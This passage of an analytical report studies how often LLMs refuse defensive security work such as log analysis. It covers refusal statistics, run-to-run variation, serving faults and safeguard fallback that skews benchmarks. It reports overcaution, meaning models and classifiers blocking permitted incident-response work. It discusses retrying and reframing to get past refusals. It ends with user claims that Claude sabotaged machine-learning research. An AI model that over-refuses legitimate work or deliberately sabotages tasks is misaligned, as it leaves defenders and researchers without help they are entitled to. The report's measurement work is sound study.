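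The students also probably pasted in few real attack logs. A helpful answer about such a log would quite likely call some line "potentially malicious", and the program would have counted that answer as a refusal. It counted no refusals, which suggests that the students mostly asked how to search or read logs. There may also have been few of these requests. If a model refuses none of $n$ independent requests, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 requests and 3% for 100.

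*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) attributes the zero refusal rate in log analysis to the lack of attack-like language in those requests. This explanation would have been a better guide for Hugging Face than the rate itself. Hugging Face's requests were full of attack commands, so anyone relying on the explanation would have expected refusals.

The models and guardrails also differed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. Anthropic also announced a new classifier on 30 June, less than two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and warned that it would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

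Anthropic lists log analysis among Fable 5's benign uses, along with incident response and malware reverse engineering, and says any blocks on such work are probably false positives caused by the safety margin. A provider's classifiers can therefore block a task that its policy allows.

### How a change in the requests changes the refusal rate

The refusal rate can also rise when the models and guardrails stay the same. Let $w$ be the share of requests that contain attack terms. The expected refusal rate is then

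$$r = w \times 30.5\% + (1-w) \times 11.2\%$$

In the competition $w$ was about 0.05, which gives the observed 12.2%. A team that is working through an intruder's commands would use attack terms far more often. If 80% of its requests contain them, the expected rate is

$$0.8 \times 30.5\% + 0.2 \times 11.2\% = 26.6\%$$

Input shift alone more than doubles the rate. Since the 30.5% is based on only about 118 requests, the result could plausibly be between about 20% and 33%.

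This calculation assumes that the refusal rate within each group stays the same, which is doubtful. Even if every request contained attack terms, the formula would give only 30.5%, yet Opus and Fable refused "a large part" of Hugging Face's work. Those models were newer and had different guardrails, but the requests were also of a different kind. A student's question that uses the word "payload" once and a log that contains hundreds of actual payloads both count as having attack terms, but there is little reason to expect a model to refuse them at the same rate. Reweighting can correct for a different mix of the kinds of request in a test, but it can't predict how a model will respond to a kind that the test left out.

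Averages published by providers have the same weakness. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that fewer than 5% of all sessions fell back to another model (The Hacker News, 2026). Most people don't use Fable for security work. If 3% of sessions concerned security, all of them could have fallen back and the average could still have been below 5%. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure the refusal rate on their own work. That rate is more relevant, provided the work they measure includes attack material.

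### Whether stating authorisation makes refusals more likely

Students who mentioned that they were authorised were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that people who try to trick it often claim to be security researchers.

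Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they wanted something risky, in which case the request itself would explain the refusal. The label is also quite loose. One of its terms is "defender", so a question about configuring Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, could count as a statement of authorisation.

To test their explanation, the researchers had a language model remove statements of authorisation from requests and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Only about 135 requests contained such statements, so the drop amounts to about eleven refusals.

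The paper describes this as rewording *refused* requests. If the researchers resent only those requests, the rate could hardly have gone up, and it would probably have fallen even with the original wording, because a model that refuses once may answer on the next attempt. Larsen's repeated runs showed such changes in small models. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news article *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security professionals report that current commercial models also vary, and may give the same request a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days. Campbell and colleagues needed to resend the original requests as a control, but they report no such control.

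In their printed example, Llama refused to write the password-trying program for a "competition try-out" but agreed to write it for a "cybersecurity challenge". The second version still suggests a contest, and the rewriting also changed other words, so the example does not show why Llama's answer changed. The researchers did not test attack terms in this way. The appendix describes the experiment as removing attack terms, but the printed instruction to the rewriting model is to keep them. The evidence therefore shows only a correlation between attack terms and refusals.

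A controlled experiment in another field suggests that the effect of authorisation is real for some models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compares responses to the same requests with and without a prefix about a supreme court. Across five sensitive topics, Llama 3.1 8B refused 84 requests in French without the prefix and 232 with it. Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B also refused more with the prefix, while Qwen 3 refused almost nothing either way. These are small models and the requests concern criminal law, so the experiment doesn't show how a large commercial model would treat a security team.

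*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to find files with password-like names in cloud storage, download them and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused the request with one introduction and complied with another, although the actions were identical. The compliance is more worrying than the refusal because the request looks a lot like theft.

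Linder and colleagues conclude that a model should judge what a request would accomplish and give little weight to the user's stated purpose, which anyone can invent. They propose weighing the answer's contribution to an attack, the harm that attack could do and the expertise it requires against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such help. Explaining an old attack log would probably do well by these criteria. Campbell wants authorisation to count for more, but wants the system around the model to signal it instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt. The two proposals are compatible because neither requires a model to believe what users say about themselves.

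### Tests of newer models

Researchers have built larger tests for false refusals in security, though mostly for programming. *PurpCode* (2025) uses two. CyberSecEval's false-refusal test contains 750 harmless requests for code that could be mistaken for attack tools. XSCode contains 589 shorter ones, which six graduate students selected by hand from more than 3,000 candidates. PurpCode-32B, a model trained to write safer code, answered over 90% of the requests in these tests and refused fewer than OpenAI's o4-mini or the Qwen3 models. But the tests ask for code, so a good score is weak evidence that a model will read an attacker's commands in a log.

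A newer model can refuse more harmless requests than its predecessor. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. By September, Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

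Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran the closest test to Hugging Face's situation in *Beyond Success Rate*. They gave models 31 questions about two recorded attacks, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, and let them search the logs for answers. The models also received 39 hacking puzzles, and each model attempted every task three times. The researchers counted refusals in the text as well as blocks reported by the provider, which Campbell and colleagues' phrase search could have missed.

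| Model | Refusals in 93 log investigations | Refusals in 117 hacking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 117 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |

In this test, the guardrails on Fable and Sol separated defensive from offensive work far better than the 2024 results suggest. But the versions that Hugging Face tried in the same month were probably Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and their results on this test, too, would have qualified them for log analysis.

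The models may have refused so rarely because their task differed from Hugging Face's in several ways. They searched the logs themselves and could look at a few events at a time, whereas Hugging Face's requests contained large amounts of attack code. They had to find particular facts, while Hugging Face also needed to know how the exploits worked. The logs also came from a public training exercise released in 2017. Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing them, so it had probably encountered the exercise in its training data. Logs from an attack that no model has seen would be a harder test of both skill and refusals.

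Kassianik and colleagues also repeated the GPT-5.6 tests after OpenAI had verified their account. Sol's success rate on the hacking puzzles rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, so authorisation attached to an account may work much better than a claim in a prompt. The researchers caution that the date and possibly OpenAI's systems had also changed. Sol's score on the log questions fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. In OpenAI's own test, removing Sol's outer safeguards had made almost no difference, but that test used advanced attack requests instead of contest puzzles. The benefit of verified access may therefore also depend heavily on what a team asks the model to do.

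## The same task run many times: what repeated trials show

In Kassianik and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5 attempted each log question three times and refused five times in all. That total doesn't show how the refusals were spread across the questions. They could have fallen on five different questions, each of which Fable answered on its other two attempts, or on just two questions, one of which Fable refused all three times. A user who kept retrying would get every answer if the refusals were scattered, but might never get an answer to a question that Fable always refuses.

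### Passing once and passing every time

Researchers pair pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts succeed, with pass@k, the probability that at least one does. For a task on which the model succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

Evaluators calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task, then average each measure across the set of tasks. The two measures are equal for a single attempt (k = 1). As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

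If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. But a 90% average can arise in other ways:

| How the model gets an average of 90% | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 90% of the time on every task | Over 0.999 | 0.43 |
| It always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest | Over 0.999 | 0.58 |
| It always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and never on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

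A test that runs each task once would give all three models about the same score. To tell them apart, a tester has to run the same tasks again.

pass@k suits work in which someone can cheaply recognise a good answer. A programmer with automated tests can ask for eight versions of a function and keep one that passes. Incidents seldom allow this. An investigator who gets two different lists of stolen credentials must go back to the log to see which is right, and the model was supposed to save that work. Some actions, such as wiping a server, also can't be tried twice.

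Refusals are a partial exception. The user can usually see a refusal and try again, so pass@k is the better measure of whether one request will eventually be answered. But in an automated investigation that stops at the first refusal, every call has to succeed, so pass^k is the better measure.

### What repeated runs of agents show

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, to test customer-service agents. Each agent talked to a customer played by another language model and could change records in a shop's or airline's database. It passed if the final database matched the correct one and its replies contained the information the customer needed. GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

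If GPT-4o had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because GPT-4o handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so some of the variation between runs came from the customer wording the same request differently.

They also showed how to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

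$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average.

#### Reliability and accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. The researchers, who work at Princeton, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had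 found errors in 24 of them. (A model can fail a task on every attempt because the answer key is wrong.)

Rabanser and colleagues ran each model on every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data and asked each model how confident it was. They combined the results into a reliability score that gave equal weight to consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the model's confidence predicted its success. They reported safety separately because an average would hide a rare but severe failure.

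Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, but reliability rose only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The models' confidence came to match their success rates more closely, but their consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded with the same meaning. This is a concern in an incident, because a tired engineer won't phrase a request the way it was phrased in the test.

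How bad this is depends on how one measures consistency. For a task with success rate $p$, Rabanser and colleagues use $(2p-1)^2$. A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an old model never solves a task and its successor solves it half the time. The successor is more useful, but the consistency score on that task drops from 1 to 0. The researchers wanted a measure that doesn't depend on ability, and theirs does show how predictable a model is. But the score can stay flat while the number of tasks a model gets right every time grows steadily. Someone choosing a model for incidents needs that number, and pass^k comes closer to measuring it.

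Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report pass^k for newer models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or giving an employee access to an application. A program then checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the records and no others.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
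|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

On a single attempt, Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine percentage points. Over 20 attempts it leads by 30 points, so a buyer who saw only the usual single-attempt score would badly underestimate the difference. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but on 78% of the tasks it passed some attempts and failed others. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, so a company that saw only the agent's messages would often not know that it needed to run the task again.

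Some recent results vary much less from run to run. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, OpenAI's Astra attempted 50 tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Its average on one attempt was 87.2%, and allowing five attempts raised this only to 88.0%, because nearly every failure was on a task that Astra never solved.

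Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to stop or change course in a long data analysis, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on tasks labelled "stop" and steadier on those labelled "go". Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. A pass^k figure from customer service is therefore weak evidence of how consistently a model will analyse logs.

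#### Stable averages and lucky passes

A model's average score can stay stable across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks change, so comparing only the averages can hide this variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 attempted the same 32 coding scenarios five times. Its overall quality score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. Yet it passed only 15 scenarios in all five runs and failed one in all five. It passed the other 16 in some runs and failed them in others.

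A single pass is also partly luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports reruns of tasks that a benchmark had already scored. Where the result changed, recorded passes tended to get worse and recorded failures tended to get better. This is regression to the mean, which happens because a good result is more likely to come from a run that went unusually well. A Claude Sonnet model passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A security team that adopts a model because it did well in one trial should therefore expect somewhat worse results later, even if neither the model nor the work has changed.

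Detecting small differences takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on a 500-task benchmark, which estimated that detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

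### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Thinking Machines got 80 different accounts of Richard Feynman at temperature 0. They differed because of rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240.

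A model computes each token's score by summing many products, so each score contains small rounding errors. These rarely matter, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

The answers differ between runs because rounding errors vary with the size of the batch of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using it. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will give the same answers. The differences are commonly blamed on the chip's processors finishing in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got the same result every time. A request may therefore get one answer on a quiet afternoon and another during a widespread attack, when many security teams are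 sending requests at once. There is no obvious reason why rounding errors would favour refusals, so a busy server would make the response to a borderline request less predictable without necessarily making refusal more likely.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that answers diverged even when every request was sent alone, so batching isn't the only cause. Servers save time by storing their work on the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when another prompt begins the same way. This reuse changes how many tokens the chip processes together, which changes the rounding. An investigator who asks a series of questions about one long log would probably trigger it often.

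Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the server. In Thinking Machines' timing test, a standard server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the best version with a fixed order took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. In 50 trials, some prompts produced up to 18 different answers with the normal settings but only one with the fix, which made the server about 34% slower on average. LMSYS recommends the fix mainly for debugging.

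Using a fixed order to make one customer's results repeatable would also slow the service for the others in the same batch, which gives a commercial provider a further reason to avoid it. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request that needed a fixed order joined ten that didn't, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell by 56%.

An agent can act differently from run to run even if its model is perfectly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent also reads live databases, web pages and clocks, which change between runs. In their example, an agent queries a database for accounts marked "active" in one run and for accounts marked "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries look almost the same but return different records, and the agent bases its next step on those records. If the agent were investigating a break-in, this difference could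 determine whether it looks at the account the intruder used.

A repeatable answer can also be a bad one. If a model's most likely response to a log is a refusal, a server with a fixed order will produce that refusal every time.

### Refusals that change from run to run

In Larsen's test of four small models on 876 harmful prompts, refusals were less consistent at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. Each model answered each prompt five times at each temperature, with only the random seed changed. At temperature 0, the label (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed between answers for 7.8% of prompts, averaged over the four models. At temperature 1, it changed for 19.4%.

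Some of these changes came from the judge, the model that assigned the labels. Larsen looked at prompts for which all five answers were exactly the same, so any difference in the labels had to come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for nine of 154 such prompts with Qwen 2.5, and for only one of 643 with Llama 3.1. A tester who counts changes in refusals should therefore also have the judge score some answers twice.

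The result also depends on the definition of refusal. Across all 20 answers per prompt, the label changed for 24.9% of prompts on average, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Many of the changes were therefore between outright refusal and partial help. For an investigator who needs the commands in a log explained, partial help may be useless or good enough, and the label doesn't show which.

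Larsen also considered an attacker who keeps repeating a prompt. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model fully complied at least once in 20 attempts. For half of those 454, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average. In the other 87% of combinations, the model never fully complied in 20 attempts, so most refusals of plainly harmful prompts were stable and a minority depended on chance.

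These rates may not apply to false refusals, since all the prompts were harmful, but the mechanism probably does. It also puts the interests of defenders and providers in conflict. Retrying helps a defender whose legitimate request sometimes gets through, but it also helps attackers, so a provider has good reason to make its refusals more consistent. Defenders would then be able to get past fewer refusals by retrying.

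### What a test without refusals can rule out

Suppose a team sends a model 60 requests and gets no refusals. If the true refusal rate is $r$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{60}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-r)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

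This is where the shortcut of dividing three by the number of runs comes from.

A rate of 4.9% sounds tolerable, but an investigation needs many calls to the model. If an agent makes 40 calls, the probability that the model refuses at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-0.049)^{40} \approx 86\%$$

So a clean test of 60 runs can't rule out that the model would refuse something in most investigations. The 4.9% is the highest rate consistent with the test result, and the true rate may well be much lower. The table shows what follows from several possible rates.

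| Refusal rate per call | Chance of at least one refusal in 40 calls | Chance of passing a 60-run test without a refusal | Clean runs that would rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 86% | 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 33% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 18% | 74% | 598 |
| 0.13% | 5% | 93% | About 2,300 |

A model that refuses 1% of requests will pass the 60-run test more often than not, but it will refuse at least one request in about a third of 40-call investigations. For a 95% chance of completing all 40 calls without a refusal, the refusal rate has to be about 0.13%. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 2,300 runs without a refusal.

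Longer investigations require even lower refusal rates. Hugging Face's log had more than 17,000 events, so reading it once at 100 events per call would take at least 170 calls. Even a model that refused only 0.13% of calls would refuse at least one call in about a fifth of such readings.

The same arithmetic applies to other failures. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake completes a 40-step task correctly only 67% of the time.

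A few repeats establish little, because under this bound a model that passes a task in five runs out of five could still have a true success rate of only 55%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates how much an agent's behaviour varies from how uncertain the tester is about it. Running more trials reduces the tester's uncertainty but doesn't make the agent more consistent.

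All these figures depend on the runs being independent and the test requests resembling the real ones. Repeating one request 60 times would give a bound for that request alone.

### Telling chance from content

If refusals happen by chance, retrying gets past most of them. At a rate of 4.9% per attempt, the model would refuse the same request twice in a row about 0.24% of the time. If an agent retried each refused call once, about 9% of 40-call investigations would end with at least one request unanswered, down from 86%. With two retries, the figure would be about 0.5%.

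Now suppose that the model always refuses 4.9% of log excerpts because of their content, and never refuses the rest. A test that sends each excerpt once would find the same refusal rate as before. The chance that a set of 40 excerpts includes at least one that the model refuses is again 86%, but retrying doesn't lower it. In practice the chance could be much higher, because the model is likely to refuse the excerpts with the most attack code, and an investigator can't skip those.

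Chance is a poor explanation for why models refused "a large part" of the work at Hugging Face. If each request had an independent 4.9% chance of refusal, the probability of refusing at least half of 40 requests would be less than one in a trillion. If Hugging Face met close to that many refusals, the models must have refused the attack logs at a far higher rate than 4.9%.

A team can find out which kind of refusal it has met by sending exactly the same request again, say ten times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier refusals don't influence the answer. If the model refuses three times out of ten, retrying will probably work. If it refuses all ten times, the true refusal rate for that request is at least 74% at 95% confidence, and the team should change something instead of retrying. With an agent, the team must also replay the same search results and files, because an agent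 that reads different log lines on each run isn't responding to the same input. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording these materials so that they can be replayed.

The next step is to vary the input. The team could remove the attack commands from the excerpt but keep the times and account names, or it could keep the excerpt and reword the question. It should also run each version ten times. If the model refuses the original all ten times and never refuses the version without commands, the commands almost certainly caused the refusals. If both versions had a 50% refusal rate, that result would occur about once in a million tries.

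It is essential to run each version of a request repeatedly. Someone who rewords a request after one refusal and then gets an answer will naturally credit the new wording. But if the model refuses that request half the time whatever the wording, a refusal followed by an answer will happen one time in four. Campbell and colleagues' experiment with statements of authorisation has this weakness.

By running many inputs several times each, a tester can measure how much of the variation in results is between inputs and how much is between runs of the same input. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* does this for the Sonnet model's scores on 87 tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so about 78% of the variation depended on the task and 22% on the run. The same calculation works for refusals. If nearly all the variation is between inputs, the team needs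 another model, different access or a different way of presenting the log. If much of it is between runs, automatic retries will help.

Most cases probably depend on both the input and chance. The content of a borderline request may give it a refusal rate of 50%, while chance determines what happens on any one attempt. Repeated runs measure that rate, and changing the request shows what raises or lowers it.

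Neither step shows which guardrail is responsible. A refusal that comes and goes can still come from a classifier, because some classifiers also check the model's answer as it is being written, and may block the answer on one run but not on the next. If a provider adds checks to an account after many risky-looking requests, retrying can also make refusals more likely. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the tenth refusal may be partly a result of the previous nine.

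The comparison is also unreliable if the provider changes its system between the two sets of runs. A team that tests the original request on Monday and the edited one on Thursday can't tell whether the edit or a system update caused a difference in the results. The team can reduce this risk by alternating the two versions within the same hour.

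## When the served system differs from the tested one: Anthropic's faults of 2025 and complaints of 2026

Providers sometimes change a system without knowing it. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, and at first the complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. When they continued, the company investigated in late August and found three separate faults in the hardware and software that serve the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes them.

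### Three faults in the servers, August and September 2025

On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some had many, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own service by 16 September.

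On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a bad configuration to its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused the software to give a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

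The remaining fault had nearly the opposite effect, because the software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic had seen a version of this in December 2024. Its models run across many chips, and some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers while others used 32-bit ones, so different steps could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a different error that the workaround had been hiding. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, where it lasted until 4 September. The company also suspected the fault in Opus 3 and reversed the change there on 12 September. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet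 4 but reversed the change there too. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

#### Why the tests missed the faults and users disagreed

If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and every one of them fails, the average score drops by less than one percentage point. A test of 500 questions on which a model scores 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a single run could not have detected the routing fault in its first weeks. Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error can correct it after reading the error message, and so still pass a test that scores only the finished program. The company's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not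 reported.

Users' reports conflicted because people were using different systems under the same model name. A programmer whose conversation was stuck on a wrong server could get worse responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through a cloud company were mostly unaffected. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not affect either service. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, when the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

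Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The faults could still have made quality depend on traffic by accident, since one grew with a change in load balancing and another appeared only at certain batch sizes.

Afterwards, Anthropic built evaluations that better distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

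### Changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next decline in quality came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month or more of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Customers who connected their own software directly to the same models were unaffected, so a tester who connected the same way would have found nothing wrong.

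On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and did slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. After users said they preferred better answers, the company restored the high default on 7 April. Until then, a benchmark score obtained at high effort overstated the performance most users were getting.

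On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The change was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made Claude Code delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It released the fix on 10 April.

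Incident responders would be especially likely to encounter such a bug, because they leave sessions open while they wait for a colleague or sleep. A test made of short tasks would never trigger it, because a session had to sit idle for an hour first.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests had not included the kind of work that the instruction harmed. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

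Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model separately, and gradually releases changes that might lower quality. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as customers, because many had been using one with experimental features.

### Safeguards that change which model answers

Rerouting creates a larger and more deliberate difference. Anthropic's apps automatically fall back from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but a customer's own software does so only if the customer has turned fallback on. If two people test the same model with the same flagged prompt, one may therefore get a good answer and the other no answer. Beyond cybersecurity, the fallback applies to most requests about biology and chemistry, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

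Mythos 5 is the same underlying model without those safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states which model each test was run on. Fable's published scores were measured with the production safeguards and fallback to Opus 4.8 in place. For many tests, however, the card gives a score only for Mythos, which most customers can't use.

| Test | Mythos 5, without safeguards | Fable 5, with safeguards | Opus 4.8 |
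|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from its compiled form) | 84–93% | Not reported | 79–88% |
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 66.0% | Not reported | 56.9% |

On ordinary software repair, the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, Fable scored 3.7 points below Mythos, and 20.9% of its runs hit a safety block, after which Opus 4.8 finished them. If the other runs went as well as they did for Mythos, success on the blocked runs must have been about 18 points lower, though some of the gap could be chance. The block rate is also more than four times the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as a ceiling for average use, and an incident responder's work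 looks more like command-line tasks than like an average session. Anthropic left ProgramBench out for Fable because its cyber classifiers block the test's central task.

Independent testers had to choose how to count a blocked request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published Fable's scores both ways. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered about 75 of the 198 questions in a score published under Fable's name. Yet Fable's overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a buyer who looked only at that score would not have known that the model refused so many science questions.

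Testers could also miss the switch because Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, not in the text of the answer. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on the diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of the switch.

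The safeguards also changed while the model's name stayed the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, replaced its hidden limit on AI development two days later, suspended the model on 12 June, and on 30 June announced the stricter cyber classifier for its return. A score from 10 June and one from July therefore come from different systems. AInauten, a news aggregator, cites a report that Fable scored about ten points lower on one set of benchmarks after its return, with the largest drop in observability (work with logs and monitoring data). The claim is third-hand and has no stated method, but a stricter cyber classifier could well have that effect.

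### The November 2026 sabotage complaints

The hidden limit of June made people quicker to suspect another. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Others soon agreed. *Claude als Saboteur?* (KIberblick, 2026) describes how a developer called Astropulse compared a model trained under Claude's supervision for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini audit other projects Claude had worked on, and reported that Gemini found "active decisions" to slow the tools down.

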